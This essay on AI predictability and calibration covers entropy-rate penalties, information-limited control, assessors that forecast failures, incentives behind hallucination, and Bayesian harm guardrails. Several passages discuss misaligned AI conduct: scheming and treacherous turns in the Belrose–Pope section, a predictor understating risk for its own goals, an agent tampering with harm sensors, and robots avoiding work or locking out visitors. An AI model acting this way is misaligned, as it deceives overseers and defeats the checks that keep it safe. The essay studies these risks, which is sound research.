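A choice among four equally likely actions has an entropy of 2 bits. The entropy is 0.47 bits for two actions with probabilities of 90% and 10%, and zero when one action is certain.

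The entropy rate is the average entropy per step over a long run, given everything that has happened so far:

h = lim (1/T) H(X₀, X₁, …, X_T) as T grows,

where Xₜ is the state at step t. Suppose a cleaning robot spends a quarter of its steps at a crossing, where it picks one of four corridors at random, and otherwise moves straight ahead. Its entropy rate is 0.5 bits per step. If it chooses between only two corridors, with probabilities of 90% and 10%, the rate is 0.12. If it takes all four in a fixed order, the rate is zero.

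Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues (2023), in *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization*, train agents to maximise

E[Σ γᵗrₜ] − k × h,

where k sets the weight of the penalty. Many standard training methods do the reverse and reward randomness, because it helps an agent explore.

The entropy at each state depends on the agent's policy, which keeps changing during training. The researchers therefore replace it with the entropy of the environment's response to each action, which does not depend on the policy. They prove that a deterministic policy that minimises this substitute also minimises the true entropy rate. In practice, a network learns to predict the next state, and the penalty is the logarithm of its squared error.

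The substitute ignores randomness in the agent's own choices. The cleaning robot would receive no penalty for picking corridors at random, as long as it reliably ended up in the corridor it picked. Jarne Ornia and colleagues consider this an advantage, because the penalty doesn't directly discourage exploration. But it also means the penalty mainly steers an agent away from parts of the environment that are hard to predict.

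In a simulated highway test, the agent earned reward for driving at a desired speed and lost reward for collisions. With k = 1, its average speed fell from 5.62 without the penalty to 5.05, and it stopped overtaking. Episodes lengthened from 24.4 to 29.6 steps, probably because it crashed less often. Average total reward rose from 18.9 to 20.9, though results varied enough between episodes that this gain is uncertain. Reward per step fell from about 0.77 to 0.71. The entropy rate fell by 0.63, meaning the typical squared error in predicting the next state roughly halved.

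However, a low entropy rate does not guarantee cautious driving. On a roundabout, the same penalty led the agent to drive through at a constant high speed, because the roundabout was the main source of unpredictability and driving fast got the agent out sooner.

Entropy also differs from predictability in Dragan and Srinivasa's sense. A robot that always takes the same strange detour has an entropy rate of zero, and a program that has recorded its past trips can forecast the next one perfectly. But the detour will still surprise a visitor who expects the direct route.

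### Charging an agent for information

An agent's behaviour can also become simpler if it has to act on less information. In *Robust Predictable Control* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021), a network compresses each observation into a code, and the agent chooses its action from the code alone. A second network predicts the next code from the present code and action. The agent receives

r + λ × (log m(z′ | z, a) − log φ(z′ | s′)),

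where r is the task reward and λ is the price of information. The present code is z, the action is a, and s′ and z′ are the next observation and its code. The prediction gives the next code a probability of m, and the compressing network gives it a probability of φ after seeing the observation.

Suppose the observation leaves no doubt about the code, so φ is 1. The agent uses 2 bits if the prediction gave that code a probability of 25%, but only 0.15 bits if it gave 90%. The agent can use fewer bits by ignoring details, learning to predict better, or going where prediction is easy.

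For a simulated two-legged walker limited to 0.3 bits per observation, this method earned a return of 3,562. A version that compressed observations with an LSTM earned 1,978, and methods that compressed each observation separately earned about 530. In a driving simulation, agents limited to fewer bits overtook fewer cars. When an agent could not change lanes, it stayed more than 30 m behind the car in front, because it needed more information when another car was within 15 m.

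The compressed policies also kept more of their reward when observations went missing, the robot became heavier, or the ground became more slippery. When an adversary made small changes to the state of a simulated four-legged robot, agents that used 3 bits or more flipped over, while those that used fewer stayed upright.

Eysenbach and colleagues also prove that an agent which acts entirely on its predictions, without looking at new observations, loses at most

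R_max × √(C/2)

compared with one that looks. Here R_max is the highest possible return and C is the information used in an episode, in units of about 1.44 bits. The guarantee is useful only when C is below 2, or about 3 bits for a whole episode, which is far less than these agents used. The experiments are therefore better evidence of robustness than the proof.

The main drawback is that policies using few bits often earn less reward on the task they were trained for, which the researchers consider probably unavoidable. The penalty can also hinder exploration, because the most informative states may be the hardest to compress. *Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control* (2025) applies a related penalty to whole sequences of actions. This penalty favours regular, repetitive gaits, which helps with walking but may suit other tasks less well.

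### When low surprise means avoiding the work

An agent can avoid unpredictable situations by keeping a long following distance, which is welcome, but also by not doing its job. Suppose a delivery robot receives an average reward of 1 per step in a busy corridor, where its entropy rate is 0.5 bits per step, and no reward on its charger, where the rate is zero. If the penalty is more than 2 per bit, the robot does best to stay on the charger. Impact penalties can make an agent inactive in the same way.

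The penalty is also highest around people whose behaviour is hard to predict. A care robot trained this way might avoid a confused patient, who may need the most help. It could also lock the door to keep visitors out, because that would make its surroundings more predictable. This would be interference, like taking the sushi before the customer can eat it.

The effect depends on which kind of surprise the designer penalises. Jarne Ornia and colleagues contrast their method with surprise-minimising reinforcement learning, which penalises an agent for entering states it has rarely visited. A robot that patrols 100 rooms in a fixed order has an entropy rate of zero, so it receives no entropy-rate penalty. If it spends equal time in each room, a penalty based on how often it visits each one would be 6.6 bits at every step, and the robot could reduce that to zero by staying in one room. Jarne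 Ornia and colleagues do not claim that minimising the entropy rate is desirable in every application.

### Forecasting where a system will fail

Zhou, Casares and colleagues (2026) argue in *Predictable artificial intelligence* that developers should prioritise predictability over performance. They define predictability as how well people can anticipate outcomes such as a system's performance and safety. A car passenger, for example, needs to know whether the car will arrive safely, but not exactly when it will brake.

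The paper illustrates the idea with six imaginary self-driving cars, all with the same average performance of 62.5%. One car's failures depend on how winding the road is, and another's on how foggy it is. The failures of two more depend on a combination of both. The remaining two fail in patterns that a simple formula based on fog and bends can't capture.

To forecast the failures, Zhou and colleagues propose an assessor, a separate model that learns from past cases and estimates the chance of success before the system runs. They define a system's unpredictability as the lowest average error that any assessor in a chosen family can achieve:

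min over p̂ of E[S(p̂, v)],

where p̂ is the assessor's forecast, v is the actual outcome and S is a scoring rule, such as the squared difference between the two. Suppose a car completes 62.5% of journeys and fails on the rest. An assessor that knows only this average has an expected squared error of 0.23. If every failure occurs on a winding road and the assessor can see the map, the error is zero.

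The owner of that car can then use it safely on straight roads. A second car that completes 80% of its journeys is better on average, but if nobody can foresee its failures, every trip carries a 20% risk of failure. The first car's owner needs other transport for 37.5% of journeys, but the first car is the better choice when a failed journey is much worse than a cancelled one.

Predictability alone doesn't make a system good. Zhou and colleagues compare programs that send customer complaints to one of five departments. A program that always chooses correctly is perfectly predictable, and so is one that always chooses wrongly. A medical system that gave every patient a dangerous dose would also be perfectly predictable.

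They also assign a predictability of 20% to a program that chooses at random. They define predictability as the chance of correctly forecasting whether the program will be right. By that definition the figure should be 80%, because a forecaster who always expects an error is right four times in five. A high rate of correct forecasts can therefore be of little use, since this forecaster can't tell anyone which complaints need checking.

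The evidence that people or programs can forecast real failures is scattered. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier work on choosing the cheapest language model likely to format data correctly, and on predicting from a prompt whether the answer will break a safety policy. They also cite research suggesting that people find AI systems harder to predict than humans. The safety critic in Recovery RL worked much like an assessor, and in most tasks it usually detected the danger before a violation occurred.

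In each of these examples, the forecaster can learn from cases similar to the new one. But its forecasts may fail under distribution shift, when users need them most. A system can also forecast its own failures by outputting a confidence estimate, which is useful only if it is well calibrated.

### Low-frequency functions and sudden turns

Forecasts based on past behaviour would be more reliable if neural networks rarely changed their behaviour abruptly. Networks tend to learn low-frequency functions, whose outputs change slowly as their inputs change. Suppose the training data are 0 at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3. The flat line y = 0 fits them, and so does y = sin(2πx), which rises to 1 at x = 0.25. A network with a low-frequency bias will tend to learn something close to the flat line. This bias is a form of the simplicity bias, which reduces accuracy on tasks that need abrupt jumps.

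Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, use this bias to argue against the danger of scheming, in which an AI system pretends to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. A treacherous turn is when such a system stops behaving well because it can now get away with it. Joe Carlsmith, a researcher on AI risk, had argued that many goals would lead a system to scheme and still earn high reward in training, while only fairly specific goals would lead it to earn that reward honestly. On this argument, training seems likely to produce a schemer unless something else favours the honest goals.

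Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks never generalise. They describe a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. The number of rules that fit those examples has more than 430 million digits, and nearly all the rules fail on other sums, but the network generalised. Bad solutions are also available to networks, as other researchers showed by deliberately training some that fitted their training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new cases. Counting solutions without weighting them by the inductive biases of training is therefore misleading.

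They then argue that the biases themselves make scheming unlikely. A schemer would have to change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle cues that it was no longer being tested, and a low-frequency function does not do this. They put the chance of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

The essay's argument about frequency is only two sentences long and does not justify so much confidence. Whether a change is abrupt depends on how the network represents its input. Adding "not" to a question changes only a few letters but can reverse the right answer, and language models learn to respond to it. Their early layers can represent two similar sentences very differently, so later layers can give different answers without being especially sensitive to small changes in their own input. The bias is also soft, so training that rewards an abrupt change can produce one.

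Behaviour can also change suddenly while the rule behind it stays the same, as with a thief who steals only when nobody is watching. Critics commenting on the essay made the related point that a system that understands its situation can serve almost any goal by giving the right answers during training. One critic accepted that deception takes more computation than honesty, but thought the extra might be negligible in a system already capable of long-term planning.

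### A simple rule can be the wrong one

The preference for simple solutions can itself cause harm. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, compare a simple solution that is slightly wrong with a complex one that does what the developers intended. A Bayesian learner balances accuracy against complexity. After n examples, it prefers the simple solution roughly as long as

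n / log n < Δλ / Δℓ.

Here Δℓ is the simple solution's extra loss per example, and Δλ is the intended solution's extra complexity. Complexity reflects how precisely the weights must be set. Simple solutions work over a wider range of weights, so they have more prior probability.

If Δλ is 10 and the simple solution's extra loss is 0.01, the learner favours the simple solution until it has seen about 9,100 examples. With an extra loss of 0.001, that number rises to about 117,000. Errors that occur only in rare situations add little to the average loss, so they take much more data to correct. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues imagine developers training a system to follow thousands of pages of specifications, where a shortcut that complies in nearly every case might be much simpler than the full set of rules. They add that compressing a trained model to run on a phone or robot could make this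 worse, because compression gives up some accuracy for simplicity.

The formula applies to Bayesian learners, but ordinary training only resembles Bayesian inference. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite experiments by Carroll and colleagues in which small transformers first approached a simpler solution and later moved to a more complex one. This supports the proposed mechanism, but the simpler solution generalised, while the more complex one memorised the training tasks. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues present the selection of a dangerous solution as a theoretical possibility, not an observed result.

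The discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay includes a harmless example of a simple but wrong rule. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to go right rather than to collect the coin. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent failed because it kept going right, not because its behaviour changed abruptly. Moving the coin to random places in a couple of percent of the training episodes fixed the problem, but the designers had to know to vary the coin's position.

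## Training models to report their uncertainty honestly

The agent that moved right instead of collecting the coin had no way to report that the level differed from its training. Many systems can output a confidence level with each answer, but ordinary training often does not reward them for reporting it accurately.

### How calibration is measured

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days when she forecasts a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other probability she forecasts. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues trace this requirement to a 1982 paper by the statistician A. P. Dawid.

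The usual measure for AI systems is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort N answers into bins by stated confidence, often ten, and calculate

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|,

where |Bₘ| is the number of answers in bin m, acc is the share of them that are right and conf is their average confidence. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence, of which 70 are right, and 100 at 60%, of which 50 are right. The ECE is ½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.15.

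A low ECE is not enough to make a model's stated confidence useful. Suppose a model correctly answers 90% of the easy questions in a test and 30% of the hard ones, with equal numbers of each. It is right 60% of the time, so its ECE is zero if it states 60% for every answer. Its ECE is also zero if it states 90% for easy questions and 30% for hard ones, but only the second method lets a user tell which answers to check.

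The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. It does distinguish these cases, at 0.24 for the constant confidence and 0.15 for the varying one. AUROC is the chance that a random right answer has a higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. It is 0.5 for the constant confidence and 0.81 for the varying one.

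### Noise and missing data

A forecast of 50% can reflect randomness in the world or a lack of data. Suppose one coin has been tossed thousands of times and landed heads half the time. Another coin is bent and has never been tossed, and every rate of heads seems equally likely. The chance of heads on the next toss is 50% for both, but more tosses would improve the forecast only for the bent coin. Researchers call uncertainty aleatoric when it comes from randomness and epistemic when it comes from a lack of data.

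If θ is a coin's unknown rate of heads and θ̄ is its average under the learner's beliefs, the variance of the next toss splits into two parts:

θ̄(1 − θ̄) = E[θ(1 − θ)] + Var(θ).

The first part comes from noise and the second from lack of data. The total is 0.25 for both coins. For the familiar coin, almost all of it comes from noise. For the bent coin, 0.167 comes from noise and 0.083 from lack of data. The part from lack of data falls to about 0.0025 after 98 tosses with 49 heads.

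Language models face both kinds of uncertainty. An obscure person's birthday is a fixed date, so a model's uncertainty about it comes from missing data. If a user asks about "phones" without saying whether they mean mobiles or landlines, more training text will not settle what they meant. A single confidence number doesn't show whether the system should look something up or ask the user to clarify.

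### Confidence far from the training data

An ordinary classifier computes a score and converts it into a probability with 1 / (1 + e^(−score)). Suppose it learns to tell two species of fish apart, using examples between 4 and 6 cm long, and its score for the larger species is 2 × (length − 5). At 6 cm it gives the larger species a probability of 88%. At 20 cm the score is 30, and the probability differs from 1 by about one part in ten trillion. The training data contained no fish near that length, and a fish that long probably belongs to neither species.

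Networks with ReLU activations have the same tendency. Their scores follow straight lines far enough from the data in any direction, and these lines usually keep rising or falling. Testing on more fish between 4 and 6 cm would not reveal the problem.

One remedy is an ensemble, which averages the predictions of several networks trained from different random weights. Training pushes the networks towards the same answers on familiar inputs, but they can disagree elsewhere, just as the straight line and the wavy curve in the first section agree at the three measured points but predict 3 and 21 at x = 3. Disagreement also helps to separate noise from lack of data. If two networks both give an event a 50% chance, this suggests that the event is unpredictable. If one gives 99% and the other 1%, the average is still 50%, but the training data did not determine the answer. This disagreement can be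 measured as the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the separate predictions, which is zero in the first case and 0.92 bits in the second.

Ensembles fail when their members share a bias. Ten fish classifiers like the one above, each trained from a different random start, would all learn a score that rises with length, so all would be nearly certain about the 20 cm fish.

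A prior over functions deals with this more directly. The most common kind, a Gaussian process, specifies how the correlation between the function's values at two inputs depends on the distance d between them. Suppose every value has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 before any data, and the correlation is k(d) = exp(−d²/2). After an exact measurement y at one point, the prediction at distance d is k(d) × y, with variance 1 − k(d)². The standard deviation is 0.47 at a distance of 0.5. At a distance of 3, it is almost exactly 1 again and the prediction is nearly zero. The prior therefore builds in high uncertainty far from the data. But the confidence near the data depends on the assumed smoothness, and the prior is misspecified if the function has abrupt jumps. The exact calculation is also slow, because its running time grows with the cube of the number of examples.

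A distance-aware output layer applies the same idea only to the last layer of a network. The earlier layers turn an input into a list of numbers, and the last layer becomes less confident as that list gets further from the lists for the training examples. This needs only one network and works with large datasets, but it fails if the earlier layers discard relevant differences between inputs. For example, a network trained to tell cats from dogs may convert a picture of a truck into numbers typical of a dog. Designers therefore also have to constrain the earlier layers to preserve distances between inputs.

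Language models can also express uncertainty in words, so much of the research on them concerns which statements training rewards.

### What a scoring rule rewards

Many tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If p is the chance that a model's best answer is right, answering earns p points on average and "I don't know" earns none. Even a random guess at someone's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average. Training on this score therefore builds in a preference for answering over saying "I don't know".

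Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting t/(1 − t) points for an error and giving 0 for abstaining. Answering then pays only if

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0.

Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. The designer can therefore choose t to set the confidence above which answering is worthwhile. The penalty for an error is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 and 9 points at t = 0.9. (Kalai and colleagues print 2 for t = 0.75, but their formula gives 3.) At t = 0.75, an answer with an 80% chance of being right scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 on average. An answer with a 60% chance scores −0.6, so abstaining is better.

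To obtain a number instead of a decision, a designer can use the Brier score. If a model states confidence q when the true chance is p, its expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

Only the first term depends on q, and it is zero when q = p. The average penalty is therefore lowest when the model states the true chance, and a scoring rule with this property is called proper. The absolute difference between confidence and outcome is not a proper score. When p is 0.7, the average penalty is 0.42 for stating 70% but only 0.30 for stating 100%, so training on this score would encourage overconfidence.

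### Why language models guess

Kalai and colleagues use these incentives to explain hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that language models often state with confidence. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

Part of their explanation concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. They show that producing valid text is at least as hard as telling valid statements from errors:

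error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures one kind of miscalibration. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, a related result gives a rough lower limit on the error rate. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a model should get at least about 20% of such facts wrong after pretraining. The share of facts seen once estimates how often unseen ones will come up. A model that names a date for an unseen person as often as the text does will almost always be wrong, because 364 of the 365 dates are errors. It could say "I don't know" more often than the text does, but δ would then be large.

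Santosh Vempala, who co-wrote the paper, calls hallucinations inevitable in Georgia Tech's *The Mathematics of AI Safety*, while OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* says they are not, because a model can abstain. The theorem is consistent with both statements, since it limits only models that stay calibrated to their training text. A program that answered only from a table and a calculator, and otherwise said "I don't know", would never hallucinate. *Innovation* (2026), a theoretical follow-up, points out that the 2024 framework on which this work builds has no separate notion of truth, so a model trained on Wikipedia counts as hallucinating whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one.

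Later training could teach a model to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks discourage this by grading answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". They also reprint OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. They recommend that existing benchmarks penalize errors and state the penalty in their instructions, a proposal Georgia Tech calls "open rubrics". If the instructions give the confidence threshold for answering, one model can do well at every threshold by adapting to it.

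The paper makes an argument about incentives and does not report training a model under the new scoring. OpenAI's results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, at least show how much the scoring can affect a ranking.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Points per 100 questions at t = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 |

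With right-or-wrong scoring, o4-mini leads by two percentage points, but OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* estimates that about 3% of the benchmark's questions or answers are faulty. Any penalty above about 0.04 points per error reverses the order. At t = 0.5, a model that abstained on every question would beat both. These 2025 models differ in many other ways, so the table doesn't show that a change in scoring caused the difference in abstention.

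### Rewarding an accurate confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, did train a model under a different score. Their method, RLCR, has the model write out its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence q. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

c − (q − c)².

When the model states the true chance p that its answer is right, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model also does best to choose the answer most likely to be right. The Brier term alone would not ensure this, because an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn −0.25, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero would earn 0. The logarithmic score, another proper rule, has the same problem even when combined with the reward for correctness. The honest answer then earns 0.5 −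 0.69 = −0.19 on average, still less than the 0 for the deliberate error.

The group trained Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with about 7 billion weights, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of these paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third to make the evidence incomplete. They then tested the model on six other question sets covering trivia, common sense, science and mathematics.

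| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other sets | ECE, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

For the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward, accuracy and ECE add up to almost exactly 1, as happens when a model claims close to 100% confidence nearly every time. Its AUROC was 0.50, so its stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Prompting this model to analyse its uncertainty reduced its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even without the analysis, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

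The improvement only partly carried over to question sets unlike the training data. RLCR's ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.21. Its Brier score on the new sets was also 0.21, modestly better than the 0.25 a model would get by always stating 50%. The Brier score with the right-or-wrong reward was 0.46.

Results were weaker when the group trained models on mathematics and tested them on other subjects. RLCR's Brier score on those subjects was 0.28, worse than the 0.25 from always stating 50% confidence, though still far better than the 0.49 for the right-or-wrong reward. A variant that first learned from 500 examples of written uncertainty analysis reached 0.24, but its accuracy on the other subjects was 43.8%, against 50.9% for plain RLCR. Damani and colleagues suggest that the extra stage made the model forget some of what it had learned.

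They also found that on unfamiliar tasks the model's confidences in mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 100%. All of these tests used questions with checkable answers, which is a milder shift from training than an agent might meet in a new environment. A proper score rewards accurate confidence only on the training questions. The confidence the model states elsewhere depends on how it generalises, and therefore on its other inductive biases.

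### Training for a chosen threshold

Other methods train the decision to answer or abstain. As *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) describes, a method called TruthRL gives +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and r for abstaining. Answering pays if 2p − 1 is greater than r, or equivalently if

p > (1 + r)/2.

The paper tests TruthRL with r at −0.5, 0 and 0.5, which correspond to thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%. Each trained model has one threshold built in. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) objects that a fixed penalty gives only one trade-off between accuracy and the share of questions answered. Its method, RLEC, lets the user specify the threshold, and the paper reports that calibration is competitive and that the model largely keeps its general abilities.

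*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) also trains one model for several trade-offs, by mixing five reward settings on mathematics problems. It compares this with a simpler approach in which an RLCR model answers only if its stated confidence is above a threshold. Users can change the threshold without retraining the model, but the threshold works as intended only where the model's confidence is well calibrated.

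An earlier method, R-Tuning, uses worked examples instead of a reward. It checks which training questions the starting model gets right, then trains the model to give the reference answer followed by "I am sure" for those questions and "I am unsure" for the rest. Training on the reference answers also teaches the model answers it did not know. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that training on new facts can reduce hallucinations at first and increase them later.

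Reinforcement learning has a different difficulty, which is that a reward for abstaining has no effect unless the model already abstains sometimes. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that limited exploration in open-ended tasks hampered earlier work that varied this reward. It compares such training with methods that need less compute, including prompts and rules for choosing which answers to release. It also warns that TruthRL's published gains are not directly comparable with its own results, because the data and training settings differ.

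### Stated and internal confidence

A language model's stated confidence is generated text, like the rest of its answer. Researchers check whether it agrees with internal signals. The simplest signal is the average probability the model gave to the tokens in its answer. Another, semantic entropy, comes from sampling several answers and grouping those that mean the same thing. If eight of ten answers name one city and two name another, the entropy is 0.72 bits, regardless of wording.

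Neither signal directly measures what a model believes. In Damani and colleagues' experiment, the token probabilities of the answer were about as poorly calibrated as the ordinary model's stated confidence, with an ECE of 0.36 on HotpotQA. The model had usually settled on an answer in its reasoning before writing it, so the answer's tokens were highly probable whether or not it was right.

A model's internal signals often contain information that its stated confidence lacks. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion weights state close to maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. It describes this as a failure to transmit an internal signal that exists. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) compared internal and stated confidence in 30 models on 10 tasks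 and concludes that information is lost between the two. Prompts that encouraged the models to be more confident raised their stated confidence without bringing it closer to the internal probabilities. According to a survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), some evidence suggests that stated confidence imitates how people express certainty in the training text.

Some models have trouble reporting a numerical confidence at all. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026), a study of degraded images, first tested three prompts on five pilot questions. With the best prompt, the model SmolVLM gave a readable confidence for only one of the five.

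A model's stated confidence can still help predict its behavior. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that stated confidence had a correlation of only about 0.3 to 0.4 with a calibrated measure based on token probabilities. In all four models tested, stated confidence was the worse predictor of whether an answer was right, but each measure helped predict when the model would abstain, even after accounting for the other.

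Calibration training can therefore correct the stated number without making it an honest report of the model's internal state. In the example of the easy and hard questions, a model that stated 60% every time was perfectly calibrated. RLCR did better, since its AUROC of 0.69 on HotpotQA shows that its confidence varied with correctness. But calibration and AUROC compare stated confidence only with outcomes, so they cannot show whether that confidence came from the same internal signals that determined the answer.

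### The cost of abstaining too often

A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors and is useless, as Kate Soule, a product director at IBM, points out in IBM's *The hidden incentives driving AI hallucinations*. As the threshold for answering rises, a model can lose many more right answers for each error it avoids. If it answers 100 questions from the earlier example, half with a 90% chance of a right answer and half with a 30% chance, it gets 60 right and 40 wrong. With a 75% threshold, it answers only the easy half and gets 45 right and 5 wrong, avoiding 35 errors but losing 15 right answers. With a 95% threshold, it answers nothing and loses the remaining 45 right answers to avoid the last 5 errors.

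Underconfidence has the same effect. If the model stated 70% confidence for the easy questions, a threshold of 75% would make it abstain on all of them, although 90% of its answers would have been right.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm an error does, which depends on the question and the user. Their scheme penalises a wrong birthday and a wrong drug dose equally. They also recognise that a model can do more than answer or abstain. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) compares abstention with hedging words such as "might" and with numerical ratings, using short stories, some of which lack the evidence needed for an answer. A model can also give a less precise answer. Kalai's birthday is in the autumn, so "sometime in autumn" would have been true and possibly useful, but a test that accepts only the exact date gives it no credit.

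## Using uncertainty to decide when to hold back

A calibrated estimate of risk makes a system safer only if it changes what the system does. The designer therefore has to choose a rule for when the system goes ahead, vetoes the action, or defers to a human or a trusted policy, given its uncertainty. Two systems with the same risk estimates can act very differently under different rules.

### Three rules for one bottle

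Suppose a laboratory robot finds an unlabelled bottle and considers emptying it into the sink. It has three hypotheses about the contents.

| Contents | Probability | Chance of harm if poured away |
|---|---|---|
| Water | 0.90 | 0.001 |
| Detergent | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| A reactive chemical | 0.01 | 0.9 |

The robot could use the average risk, which is 0.90 × 0.001 + 0.09 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.9, or about 0.012. It could also use the worst case among the hypotheses that are likely enough to matter. If it ignores hypotheses with a probability below 5%, the worst case is detergent, with a risk of 0.02. If it ignores only those below 0.5%, the worst case is the reactive chemical, with a risk of 0.9. If the designer accepts risks of up to 0.05, the robot would empty the bottle under the average rule and the 5% cutoff, but not under the 0.5% cutoff.

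The average is the correct estimate if the three probabilities are correct. But more than three quarters of it comes from the reactive chemical, and small probabilities like that one are hard to check. If the chemical's probability were 5% and the water's 86%, the average would rise to about 0.048. The 0.5% cutoff gives 0.9 either way, because it depends only on which hypotheses pass. But with the cutoff, one alarming hypothesis can block an action that is almost certainly harmless.

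### A bound on the probability of harm

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, work out when a worst-case rule comes with a guarantee. They define a theory as a complete hypothesis about how the world works, which gives each action a probability of harm. They want an upper limit on the probability of harm under the true theory, without knowing which theory is true.

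The easier case is when the observations are independent samples from one fixed distribution. If the true theory has a prior above zero, its posterior then approaches 1. From some point on, the true risk is no higher than the risk under whichever theory maximises

P(theory | data) × P(harm | theory, action).

For the bottle, these products are 0.0009, 0.0018 and 0.009, so the rule selects the reactive chemical and gives a risk of 0.9. The theorem does not specify how much data is enough.

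An agent's observations are not independent samples, because its own actions affect what it sees. For this case, the method ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps a theory only if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. Detergent passes if α is at most 0.09/0.99, or 0.091, and the reactive chemical passes if α is at most 0.01. An α of 0.05 therefore gives a risk of 0.02, and an α of 0.005 gives 0.9, as the two cutoffs did. The guarantee requires

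α < δ × P(true theory),

where P is the prior. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk then never exceeds the highest risk among the theories kept, at any time and for any action.

The proof uses the fact that evidence produced by the true theory rarely counts heavily against it. The reciprocal of the true theory's posterior probability does not rise on average, so the chance that this reciprocal ever grows twentyfold is at most one in 20. For example, if the true theory starts at 10%, there is at most a 5% chance that its probability ever falls below 0.5%.

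Bengio and colleagues tested the rules on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten features, which are on or off, and its average payout equals the number of valuable features that are on. The agent can see the features but doesn't know which are valuable, so it starts with 1,024 equally likely theories. The machine explodes if a payout exceeds a threshold, so the most rewarding arms are also the most dangerous. An episode lasts at most 25 pulls, and each guardrail rejects any pull whose estimated risk is above a limit.

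Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions when the limit was 10% per pull, since 25 pulls at that risk give a 93% chance of at least one. A guardrail based on the average risk prevented explosions at low limits but not at high ones. The worst-case rule rarely rejected anything when α was near 1. When α was near 0, it rejected almost every pull, so there were few explosions and little reward. At intermediate values, it did about as well as the average-risk guardrail. A 95% guarantee in this game requires an α below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005, which is towards the low end of the range, where the guardrail is of little use. The experiment illustrates the trade-off between safety and reward, but it does not show that the worst-case rule is better than averaging.

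An agent might also tamper with the sensors that record harm. Until the sensors first fail, a theory that predicts harm and one that predicts recorded harm fit the data equally well. A low enough α keeps both theories, so the guardrail can reject tampering before it first happens, if tampering counts as harm under the true theory.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

These rules assume that the predictor estimates risk honestly. A predictor with its own goals could understate the risk of actions that serve those goals. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system meant to predict what will happen without preferring any outcome. In *The Scientist AI*, an overview from the research organisation LawZero, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues describe an agent as having intelligence, goals and a range of possible actions. They want to build a system with intelligence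 but no goals and only a limited range of actions.

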